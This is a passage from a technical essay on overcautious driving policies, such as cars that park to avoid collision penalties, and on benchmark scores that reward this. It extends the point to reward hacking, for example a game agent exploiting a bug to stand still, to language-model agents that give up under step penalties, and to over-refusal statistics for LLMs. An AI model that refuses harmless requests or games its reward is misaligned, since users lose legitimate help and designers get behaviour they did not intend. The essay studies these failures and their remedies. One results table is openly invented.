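| Distance from the recorded human path | A large error along the direction of travel | Several manoeuvres may be reasonable |
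| Collisions in which others hit the car | A rise while at-fault collisions fall | Replayed traffic cannot brake |

The time gap is the distance to the car ahead divided by the agent's speed. A car 20 metres behind another has a gap of 2 seconds at 10 m/s and 10 seconds at 2 m/s, so driving very slowly lengthens the gap even at a normal distance. The time gap is best measured only above a minimum speed, with stopped time reported separately.

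Splitting the agent's distance from the recorded human into forward and sideways errors helps to tell slowness from swerving. If the human drives straight at 10 m/s for 8 seconds and the agent stays parked, the agent ends 80 metres behind with no sideways error. A swerving car has a sideways error too. Neither error proves a fault in a single scene because, as Montali and colleagues point out, a driver usually has more than one realistic option. Over thousands of scenes, though, a normal driver should be ahead of the recorded human about as often as behind.

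### What the benchmarks reward

A designer who tests on a public benchmark needs to know how much the score falls when the car drives less. nuPlan scores a run by taking a weighted average of four terms and multiplying it by several factors that can reduce it to zero. The terms are time to collision (weight 5), progress relative to the human (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). The "making progress" factor is 0 if the car covers less than a fifth of the human's distance, according to *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025). A car that never moves therefore scores 0 in any run where the human drove on.

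A slow car does much better. If it covers a share $p$ of the human's distance and nothing else goes wrong, its score is

$$\frac{5 + 5p + 4 + 2}{16} = \frac{11 + 5p}{16} \quad \text{for } p \ge 0.2.$$

| Share of the human's distance | nuPlan score |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.84 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

In nuPlan's replayed traffic, the imitation learner UrbanDriver scored 0.68 and a simple rule-based planner scored 0.73. A car that drove a fifth as far as the human without incident would have scored higher than both.

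In a 15-second run that starts at the human's speed of 10 m/s, a car that brakes gently, at 1.5 m/s², stops after 33 metres and just under 7 seconds. If it stays parked while the human covers 150 metres, it makes 22% of the human's progress but still scores 0.76. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics "reward conservative driving", and that a planner that avoids collisions and stays on the road may outscore one that tries to drive like a human.

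The separate terms are more informative than the total. In the replayed-traffic part of the first nuPlan competition, the overall winner passed the "making progress" check in 99.4% of runs, and the third-placed planner passed it in 92.9%. *nuPlan-R* (2025), an extension of the benchmark with its own reactive traffic, adds a success rate that counts extremely low progress as a failure. But it defines success as any score above zero, so the car that parks after 33 metres would still count as a success.

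A tendency to stop is also hard to detect in easy scenes. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) describes PDM-Closed, a leading nuPlan planner that simulates several candidate paths and brakes to a stop if all of them contain an infraction. Its near-perfect score on a standard nuPlan test set suggests that it rarely gets stuck there. It has more chances to fail in harder scenes, such as when a parked vehicle blocks the lane.

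NAVSIM, a related benchmark, is more lenient towards stopping. It simulates only four seconds, with replayed traffic, and *S2Planner* (2026) gives its score as

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12},$$

where NC stands for no at-fault collisions, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Nothing here sets the score to zero for lack of progress. A plan to stay parked, for a car already at rest, has EP = 0 and can have 1 everywhere else, which gives 7/12, or 0.58. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), the time-to-collision check skips a stopped car, and EP defaults to 1 when even the reference planner could make little progress. In a traffic jam, the parked plan can therefore score a perfect 1.

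A car that never moves scores 0 on the CARLA leaderboard, because route completion is a factor in the driving score. *PaaS* (2023) reports that a run ends after the car has been blocked for 180 seconds, and *SimLingo* (2025) adds that it ends when the car exceeds the time allowed for the route. A very slow car can still score well if it finishes in time and the leaderboard version does not penalise low speed.

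A car can even score higher by stopping partway than by finishing the route. Suppose it commits one infraction per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route, and each infraction multiplies its score by 0.6. If it parks after 2 kilometres, it scores $20 \times 0.6^2 = 7.2$. If it finishes, it scores $100 \times 0.6^{10} = 0.6$. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that agents benefited from stopping early under version 2.0 of the leaderboard, where the best score was only 6.8 out of 100. Version 2.1 changed the penalty to favour finishing the route. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses a normalised score for long routes, which removes the same distortion. It also reports the share of short Bench2Drive scenarios that the car solves, a measure that counts severe and mild failures the same.

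The Waymo Open Sim Agents benchmark measures human likeness instead of driving quality. An entrant simulates up to 128 road users for 8 seconds, 32 times per scene. The benchmark then uses those simulations to calculate how probable the real recording is on nine measures, such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and road departures. The final score is a weighted average in which collisions and road departures count double.

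That weighting helps a simulation in which nobody moves. Nobody collides or leaves the road in it, as in nearly all the recordings, so the collision and off-road measures alone would contribute about 4/11, or 0.36, to its score. This is only an estimate, because Montali and colleagues do not report a stationary baseline. An agent that continues at its last recorded speed and heading scored 0.287 in total, the best entry in the 2023 competition scored 0.645, and a direct copy of the recordings scored 0.722. A frozen simulation would therefore probably rank well below a good model but above some simple moving ones. For a car that is only somewhat too slow, the separate speed score is more useful than the total.

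Designers who use simulated drivers to test another car have another reason to check that those drivers behave like humans. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) built traffic that a user can make safer or slower by turning up separate reward channels. Each channel is a negative sum of penalties, so an agent can score well by stalling. They conclude that designers should read these scores alongside checks that the motion is physically plausible.

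### A test procedure

The tests should compare the trained policy with three baselines, all from the same starting positions. A stationary policy shows what score each measure gives for doing nothing. The imitation-only policy, saved before the designer added the penalty, shows what the penalty changed. The human recordings show normal driving in those scenes. If a measure ranks the stationary policy near the top, it cannot detect excessive caution and should not be used to choose which policy to keep.

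The program should also log the imitation and penalty parts of the return separately. Suppose the total rises from −30 to −12 during training. If the imitation part stays at −5 and the penalty part improves from −25 to −7, the car has learned to avoid crashes without driving less like a human. If the penalty part reaches −2 while the imitation part falls to −10, the total is the same, but the car has reduced its penalties further by driving less like a human. If the reward includes a warning zone or a braking penalty, logging each term separately shows which one the policy responds to. In adversarial imitation, comparing finished policies requires fresh critics, as described earlier, or a fixed measure such as the distribution of speeds.

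The next step is to train policies at several weights, including 0, with a few random seeds each, and to plot collisions against progress. A straight line from the imitation-only policy to the stationary one makes the plot easier to read. A car that chose at random before each trip whether to imitate or stay parked would fall on this line, because its at-fault collisions and its progress would drop in proportion. A trained policy on the line crashes as often per kilometre as plain imitation, so it has fewer collisions only because it drives less. A policy below the line crashes less per kilometre. It may be more skilled, or it may just have more time to react because it drives slowly, so the plot can't replace the other measures.

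Someone also has to watch rollouts. A random sample gives an idea of ordinary behaviour, and the runs with the least progress or the longest stops show what the caution looks like. For each stop, the viewer can note whether there was a red light, a queue, a pedestrian or nothing. Li and colleagues used a video to help describe how their car swerved, which a table of average speeds would not have shown, although it would have shown that the car was slow.

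### Situations that require assertiveness

An overly cautious policy can do well on an open road and fail wherever progress depends on taking a gap. The test set should therefore include merges, lane changes in dense traffic, turns across oncoming traffic without a dedicated signal, and parked vehicles that block part of the lane. The designer should report the results for each situation separately, because an average can hide large differences. UrbanDriver's average nuPlan score in replayed traffic was 0.68, but it scored 0.94 in scenes where the human was stationary in traffic, 0.48 at the start of left turns and 0.14 at the start of right turns. These scores do not show whether the failures were crashes or excessive caution.

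A test of the decision to turn left should begin with the car waiting at the line. By nuPlan's definition, a "starting left turn" scene begins too late for this, when the car is already moving into the intersection and the human driver has decided to go.

The run also has to last long enough. If oncoming cars arrive at random, one every 5 seconds on average, a driver who needs a gap of $g$ seconds waits on average

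$$5\left(e^{g/5} - \frac{g}{5} - 1\right)$$

seconds for one. A driver who accepts 6 seconds waits about 6 seconds. One who insists on 10 waits about 22, and one who insists on 15 waits about 80. In a 15-second run, the last two would often look the same, although only one of them would cause a long queue. Recording the shortest gap that the car accepts and the longest that it refuses distinguishes them sooner.

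The designer should run these scenes with both replayed and reactive traffic, because the two have opposite biases. Montali and colleagues write that replayed cars seem far more aggressive than real drivers. Cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets speed from the distance to the car ahead, are too accommodating. nuPlan's reactive mode uses this formula for vehicles but replays pedestrians and cyclists.

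A policy is probably too cautious if it makes poor progress in both replayed and reactive traffic, and other cars often hit its car from behind in replayed traffic but seldom in reactive traffic. The choice of traffic can also change a comparison between planners. Jaeger and colleagues report that Diffusion Planner trails PDM-Closed by a particularly large margin in reactive traffic, at 10 points.

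### An invented set of results

This table uses invented numbers for a designer who tested each policy in 1,000 runs with replayed traffic. Stopped time includes only moments when the human was moving, and the last column includes only turns the human completed across oncoming traffic.

| Policy (invented data) | At-fault collisions | Hit by others | Progress | Time stopped | Turns completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
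| Human recordings | 4 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Stationary | 0 | 180 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation only | 40 | 9 | 97% | 2% | 91% |
| Penalty weight 2 | 27 | 10 | 96% | 2% | 92% |
| Penalty weight 10 | 18 | 12 | 93% | 4% | 88% |
| Penalty weight 50 | 14 | 64 | 35% | 47% | 12% |

The policy with weight 50 has the fewest at-fault collisions of the four trained policies, but the designer should reject it. It covers about a third of the human's distance and completes about one turn in eight. Dividing its collisions by its progress gives $14/0.35 = 40$ per 1,000 full routes, compared with $40/0.97 = 41$ for imitation alone, so it lies almost exactly on the line between imitating and parking. It also has only four fewer collisions than the policy with weight 10, which is less than the standard error of the difference, between five and six.

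Other cars hit the policy's car 64 times. In reactive traffic, most of these collisions would disappear and the policy would look safer than it does here, so the designer should not rely on collisions alone to detect excessive caution.

Weight 10 is the best candidate. It has fewer than half as many at-fault collisions as the imitator, but makes four points less progress. Its lead over weight 2 is nine collisions, which is only 1.3 standard errors and could be chance, so the designer should run more tests of these two before choosing.

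### From symptom to repair

Earlier sections describe the repairs in this table. The checks matter because the same symptom can have more than one cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops everywhere, even on an empty road | Stopping is the best policy at this weight, or training got stuck | Score it against the imitation-only policy on the same objective | Lower the weight or reward progress; if stuck, start from the imitator and raise the weight in stages |
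| Stops or creeps only near others | The warning zone covers normal driving, or the learner lacks skill in traffic | Apply the penalty to the human recordings | Narrow the zone or use potential-based shaping; if skill is lacking, add difficult scenes |
| Swerves to avoid others or lose speed | The weight is too high, and the policy has not learned to brake or the critic scores braking badly | Compare the critic's scores for braking and turning | Lower the weight and keep the policy close to the imitator with a KL penalty |
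| Ends runs early by crashing or leaving the road | The reward at each step is mostly negative | Compare the total for an immediate crash with that for a full run | Give all runs the same length, or score the time after a run ends |
| Is cautious at first but recovers with training | The learner's early crashes dominated the updates | Continue training with several seeds | Train for longer, or phase the penalty in |

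The fix for swerving has the least support because the explanations for swerving are conjecture. When a designer uses a collision limit instead of a fixed weight, fading caution may also mean that the multiplier overshot and is slowly falling. A plot of the multiplier over training would show this.

### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

Excessive caution also causes problems for other people on the road. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo operated about 1,000 robotaxis. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that cars froze mid-ride across the city. AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other cars to swerve around them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*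 (2025) points out that hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency responders after an earthquake or during a fire.

In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for a confirmation check first. It says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting. Waymo had set up the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was smaller. It said it would give the cars more information about outages so that they could drive "more decisively".

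Other reports describe smaller blockages. In March 2026, FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* reported that cars repeatedly got stuck on the same right turn. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes two Waymo cars that sat facing a turn while traffic built up behind one of them, until one turned right. It also mentions a car that stopped on a causeway in January 2026 and held up at least a dozen others.

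None of these sources links the stoppages to a training reward. Waymo attributes the San Francisco delays to its confirmation procedure, and FOX 11 calls the technical cause in Culver City unclear. The incidents are therefore evidence of the problems stopped vehicles cause, but not of how often a collision penalty makes vehicles stop.

They do suggest situations that a test set could include, such as a traffic light that has gone dark or a meeting between two copies of the same policy, where each may wait for the other when a human would have gone first. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. A test with one learned car among recorded human drivers would never show this. The confirmation backlog likewise appeared only because many cars asked for help at once.

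Waymo's cars have also made the opposite mistake of not being cautious enough. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a recall over how the cars handled closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections, after incidents that included a car trying to drive past a rolling police roadblock. A designer who makes a policy more decisive should therefore repeat the collision tests and include scenes where stopping is correct.

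## The same reward error in other systems

A driving agent that parks to avoid collisions is a case of *reward misspecification*, a mismatch between the reward an agent trains on and what its designer wants. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, divide such mismatches into three kinds:

- With *wrong weights*, the reward measures the right things but gets their relative importance wrong.
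- With a *wrong quantity*, it measures something that only stands in for what the designer cares about, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- With *wrong scope*, it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

A collision penalty can go wrong in each of these ways. Li, Song and Ermon attributed the InfoGAIL failure to a weight that was too high. A penalty for driving within half a metre of the road edge uses distance as a stand-in for danger, which is wrong wherever people drive safely that close. A penalty that counts only the agent's own collisions leaves out the delay to drivers stuck behind it. Lowering the weight fully fixes only the first error. In the other two cases, it also weakens the part of the penalty that was working.

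### The car that would not merge

Pan and colleagues wrote nine wrong rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each wrong reward, scored the agents on the true reward, and repeated this with increasingly large networks.

| Kind of error | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
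| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine rewards are too few to show which kind of error is worst. All four wrong weights gave some term too little importance, so none of them reproduces an excessive collision penalty. One of the three weight errors that look harmless in the table caused damage in another test. In Riverraid, the reward penalised jerky movement too little, and the true reward rose and then fell with longer training.

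The traffic task whose reward measured the wrong quantity is the most similar to the driving failures. Human-like simulated cars drove along a highway, and the agent controlled cars joining from an on-ramp. The designer wanted a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp.

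An invented example shows why waiting on the ramp scored well. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the last car merges, all 21 drive at 20 m/s. If it waits, the other 20 drive at 25 m/s, and the average speed rises to 23.8 m/s even though one car is standing still. Over a kilometre, every trip takes 50 seconds if the car merges. If it waits and its own trip takes ten minutes, the average trip takes 67 seconds.

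Better driving skill would not have got the car in the on-ramp task moving, because even a perfect merge slows the other cars down. A larger network may fix excessive caution caused by poor driving skill, but in this task the larger network caused the car to stop.

Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a *phase transition*. They found four, and conclude that extrapolating from weaker agents isn't enough to predict what stronger ones will do. The networks in these 2022 experiments were tiny by current standards, so the sizes at which their behaviour changed can't be applied to today's systems. But the experiments show that a reward that worked with a small network needs to be tested again with a larger one.

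They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how far a policy's choices in each situation differed from those of a trusted policy. They had 23 policies for the merging task whose reward used the wrong quantity, and seven were bad. Given one bad and one acceptable policy, a perfect detector would always rate the bad one as more suspicious, and guessing would do so half the time. Two detectors that averaged the differences over a run were right 53% and 55% of the time. A third, which used the range of the differences, was right 71% of the time. This is another reason not to rely on a KL penalty alone to prevent stopping.

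A second case of inaction came from Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane up a river. Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying alive and for shooting as little as possible. Most of the agents flew better as their networks grew, and their game scores improved. But some found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. The stationary plane met no enemies and never had to shoot, so the agent collected the survival reward without risk.

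### Is standing still reward hacking?

People usually speak of *reward hacking* when an agent scores well in a way its designer didn't want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total that a policy earns under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its total under the reward used for training. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

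$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, some change of policy would look like an improvement in training and actually make things worse.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot can never raise its score by cleaning fewer rooms. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though two clean rooms are better than one. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes safe, but it is hard to tell in advance when.

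The main theorem shows that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same total. This is because a policy's total is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. With all policies available, those frequencies can vary in every direction. If two rewards rank policies differently and neither gives every policy the same total, some change in the frequencies raises one total and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible in training doesn't help. For a finite list of policies, though, there is always some simpler or finer reward that never conflicts with the true one.

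The three driving behaviours illustrate both results, if each has a fixed imitation gap. Penalty weights of 13 and 17 give the same ranking of the three: slow driving is best, normal following second and stopping last. The two weights disagree once there is a fourth policy that tosses a coin between slow driving and stopping. At 13, following has a loss of 0.75 and the coin toss 0.865, so following ranks higher. At 17, following has a loss of 0.95 and the coin toss 0.885, so the coin toss ranks higher. When mixtures like this are allowed, any error in the weight, however small, makes the reward hackable.

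Some errors in the weight do no harm. A designer who should have used 13 but used 39 would still get slow driving as the best policy. Skalse and colleagues make the same point, writing that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and concede that their definition is arguably too strict. Their proofs also assume a fixed reward and a finite number of states, while the reward in adversarial imitation changes with the critic.

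*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical threshold. It defines reward hacking as optimising a training reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and ending up with less true reward than the base policy earned. In its traffic example, the base policy is typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. For an imitation learner, the natural base policy is the imitation-only one, saved before the penalty was added. If the car trained with the penalty crawls along, and the designer, weighing crashes and delays together, prefers the imitation-only car, this counts as reward hacking. The InfoGAIL car probably fits the definition, although Li, Song and Ermon did not measure the true reward needed to confirm this.

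On the other reading, the car optimised correctly and the designer specified a bad trade-off. In the three-behaviour example, the car parks when the collision penalty has a weight of 50, but it exploits no bug, and the penalty measures collisions accurately. A person who crashed on one trip in twenty and thought crashes that serious would also stay at home. The same weight would suit a more skilful learner, so the designer's mistake may have been to overestimate this one's skill. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified when the resulting policy fails to meet the user's expectations, and lists the user's false beliefs about the agent among the causes.

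The two readings are compatible, since one is a judgment of the result and the other is an explanation of it. The second is more useful for choosing a repair. The plane held at the start of its level, the bicycle that circled near its starting point and the car that sat through green lights to wait for the next red each exploited a specific flaw that a designer can remove. When a car parks because the penalty weight is high, there is no such flaw to remove, and if the weight reflects the real harm of a crash, the reward isn't at fault.

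Skalse and colleagues suggest imitation learning and constrained training as possible alternatives to optimising a reward. Adding a collision penalty to an imitator makes it optimise a reward again, which brings back some of the risk that imitation had avoided.

### Robots that freeze with no reward to blame

An agent can stand still without having learned to. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, studied robots that move through crowds by predicting where people will walk and planning a path around them. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe and the robot stops. Trautman and Krause call this the *freezing robot* problem. It can occur without a training reward, so there may be no penalty weight to lower.

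Trautman and Krause found that the problem had little to do with uncertainty or with the prediction of each individual. Uncertainty does grow as the robot looks further ahead, until the areas where each person might be cover the whole path. But a robot 60 cm wide would find no room to pass between people walking towards it with gaps of 40 cm between them, even with a perfect forecast of where they would walk if the robot weren't there. Real people would step aside, but a planner that predicts their movements independently of the robot cannot account for this.

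*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) argues that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates cooperation, and develops a prediction model in which people and the robot make room for each other. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) counts unnecessary manoeuvres as part of the same problem, so neither freezing nor swerving proves that the reward is bad.

A driving policy could learn the same false assumption from its simulator. Cars in replayed traffic never make room, so the policy may learn that moving into a dense lane usually ends in a collision. Lowering the penalty weight would then get it to merge only by making those collisions count for less. Training it among cars that react would let it learn that other drivers yield. If a policy freezes only in dense traffic, its designer should therefore check whether the simulated cars react before changing the weight.

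### A language-model agent that stopped trying

Language-model agents carry out tasks in several steps, for example by running commands on a computer. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, July 2026) studies penalties for bad steps, such as running a destructive command or repeating a request that someone has just refused. A reward for finishing the task doesn't discourage these steps, and breaking the rules is often quicker.

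Li and Shi's agents attempt the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If four attempts at a proof all fail, a reward for success alone gives each a score of 0, and the agent learns nothing. Suppose the reward is instead a penalty of 1 per error. Three of the attempts make one, two and three errors, and the fourth gives up at once and makes none. The scores are −1, −2, −3 and 0, with an average of −1.5, so giving up gets the strongest reinforcement. They call this the *inaction trap*.

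The same reward error was tested on mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that checks each step, using a model called Qwen3-30B. One version received only a penalty for steps that Lean rejected, with no reward for a finished proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three training runs. A version that also received credit for good steps collapsed in two runs and reached full success in the third. Three other versions without a penalty kept succeeding in every run.

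A separate experiment combined the penalty with an outcome reward. It used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent types real commands into a computer. The figures are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations.

| | Penalty and outcome reward | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Task success rate | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
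| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The penalty cut violations by more than 80%, and the agent did more work, so it hadn't become too cautious. It is much less clear whether the penalty made the agent worse at its tasks. Both versions failed about nine times out of ten, so even a real loss of ability would be hard to see, a limitation Li and Shi acknowledge. The two experiments support the same explanation, but they don't form a single controlled comparison, because they differ in task, model and type of violation, and TerminalBench had no version with the penalty alone.

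Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments:

1. Penalise specific bad actions that a program can verify. Don't penalise a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action, such as checking a file before changing it.
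4. Make sure the agent can find the correct behaviour early in training, if necessary from a few demonstrations, and choose targets that it cannot game.

The second rule matters most for a collision penalty, and the driving results agree with it. The fourth corresponds to starting from a competent imitator. But the first doesn't carry over well. A language-model agent can end its run, while time keeps passing for a parked car. A small penalty for each second without progress therefore gives the car a reason to move, as long as it can't avoid the penalty by crashing to end the run. The first rule also doesn't guarantee that the car will move, because a collision is a specific, verifiable event and penalizing it can still leave a car parked.

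One of Li and Shi's own experiments shows that the rules must be chosen carefully even for language models. In simulated airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before making a change led the agent into inaction within a few rounds of training, because it could obey them by never making any changes. Rules specific to the airline's procedures prevented this, but on average the agent did no better than with the outcome reward alone. The hard part of these tasks was working out what the customer wanted, which no simple rule could check.

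Li and Shi also tried replacing the fixed rules with a copy of the same model that judged whether each action was a violation. This judge flagged every violation, and 94% of the actions it flagged were violations. But agents trained on its judgments committed 0.94 violations per episode, against 0.38 with the fixed rules, and never completed the task. Li and Shi attribute this to the false positives, because a version of the judge that stayed fixed during training failed in the same way. With the rules, average success was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one success in three runs would give, so this experiment is weak evidence that the rules work.

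Bojie Li works for Pine AI, which sells an assistant that makes phone calls and deals with customer service, so he has a commercial interest in showing that such agents can learn to follow rules. According to the acknowledgements, a coding agent did the planning, coding, experiments and writing while the two authors directed and reviewed it by voice. The paper shows small signs of haste, such as a figure with three training runs in its heading but five in its caption. Independent replication would be valuable, especially on tasks the agent usually completes.

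### Refusing harmless requests

The most familiar form of excessive caution in language models is *over-refusal*, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, Llama-3-8B refused to help create a website for debating free speech.

A reward for harmlessness can cause this because a refusal is harmless whatever the request was. Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless request earns 1, an answer to a harmful request costs $r$, and a refusal earns 0. If the model gives a request a probability $q$ of being harmful, answering has a higher expected reward only when

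$$(1-q) - rq > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\quad q < \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

With $r = 1$, the model should answer anything that is more likely harmless than harmful. With $r = 99$, it should refuse anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. This threshold has the same form as the indifference point between driving and standing still. Like a skilful driver, a model that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests well can still act under a high penalty. It can answer most harmless requests because it gives them a very low $q$.

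Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, show how developers guard against over-refusal in training. On harmful prompts, the model's reward is 1 minus the harm score that a moderation program gives its answer, so a plain refusal gets nearly the maximum. To keep the model from refusing everything, they mix in harmless prompts and reward helpful answers to them. They also add a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the one it started from. Designers of driving systems take similar measures when they reward progress and keep the policy close to the imitator.

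The mixture works only if its harmless prompts resemble the ones that the model wrongly refuses. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless parts of the harmful training prompts, such as a topic or phrase that the model comes to associate with refusing. The test questions that its models wrongly refused were more similar to these triggers than the questions they answered. General-purpose harmless data, such as the Alpaca set, contains few of these triggers, and training on harmless examples built from the triggers reduced over-refusal more. Zhang and colleagues' generated traffic scenes similarly gave the learner practice in the situations where it made mistakes.

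### How often models refuse

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly available models, most of them older, on several sets of prompts. The results below come from OR-Bench, which contains both harmful prompts and harmless ones that look risky.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
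| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (coefficient −0.032), so a high refusal rate is no evidence that a model is safe. But this doesn't show that a developer can reduce refusals in a given model without making it less safe, because the models differ in how well they recognise harm, just as drivers differ in skill. The trade-off appears when the same model is trained with different penalties, which the audit did not test. Automated judges classified the answers, and two of them agreed much better on refusals than on harmful answers.

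Newer models do well on the older tests but much worse on some specialised ones. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the harmless ones, though there were only 12 of these, each tried five times. Refusal rates vary widely between developers. Over all prompts, including harmful and borderline ones, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% and DeepSeek R1 refused none. One alternative framing of the prompts raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate over all prompts from 0.6% to 86.7%.

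A refusal rate can also include requests that a filter blocked, not the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the model's written refusals separately from blocks by the filters that the provider places before and after it. On OR-Bench-Hard, a more difficult set of harmless prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%.

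### Remedies beyond a smaller penalty

Some remedies aim to help models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about a request before answering. It reports a better balance between safety and refusals than the same kind of training without reasoning. Kim and Kumar argue that such methods solve only part of the problem, because the reasoning often just justifies a decision the model would have made anyway. Their method rewards the model for considering harmful readings of a request before it gives a safe answer. In tests of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, they report that it led to less over-refusal than the earlier method.

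Another remedy changes what counts as a safe answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a training reward that increases with helpfulness and penalises unsafe answers according to their severity. A model can then give general information and leave out dangerous detail, instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. In OpenAI's own evaluations, GPT-5, which was trained this way, was safer than the older o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and much more helpful. The two models differ in many other respects, but OpenAI's controlled experiments pointed the same way.

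*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. Its method makes what the model says in a refusal more useful but doesn't change when the model refuses, so a harmless question can still go unanswered.

### Where the comparison with driving breaks

In both cases, an agent can satisfy the safety term with a response that takes no skill, and an agent with better judgement needs that response less often. Tests should report the refusal rate on harmless prompts alongside the harmful-answer rate, just as they should report progress alongside the collision rate.

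The likeness is weaker when it comes to causes. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that over-refusal also arises when a model trains only on correct examples, with no reward at all. The examples tell the model to refuse harmful prompts and to answer harmless ones, including those that look risky. To see what goes wrong, take a risky-looking but harmless prompt $x$ and define the model's preference for refusing it as

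$$m = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p(\text{helpful answer} \mid x).$$

A training step on harmful prompts changes the network's weights, which also changes $m$ for this prompt. Chen and colleagues show that $m$ rises if the step is more similar to one that would teach the model to refuse $x$ than to one that would teach it to answer $x$. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, the steps were more similar to the refusal step. Steps on different harmful prompts were also very similar to each other, so their effects added up, while steps on harmless prompts pointed in more varied directions.

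Changing a penalty weight cannot fix this over-refusal, because there is no penalty. Reducing the influence of the harmful examples might weaken the refusals that the developer wants. When Chen and colleagues train on harmless prompts that look risky, they instead remove the part of each training step that lies along the directions shared by the harmful prompts. They also train the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. They report a relative reduction in over-refusal of up to 14% compared with the next-best method, with no loss of safety. Cloning can likewise teach a car to stay stopped without any penalty, but this has a different cause from the driving failures in which a large penalty made a working imitator crawl.

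Harm is also harder to observe than a crash. A simulator can register every collision exactly, but a person or another model has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the harm depends on what the user intends to do with it. Some users disguise harmful requests as harmless ones, which has no close parallel in ordinary traffic. A parked car doesn't drive into anyone, but Airavata's results suggest that refusing more doesn't reliably protect against these users.

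Training a model differently may not fix over-refusal. The provider's filter caused about three quarters of Claude Opus 5's failures to answer harmless prompts on OR-Bench-Hard, so a perfect training reward could have removed at most the remaining quarter.
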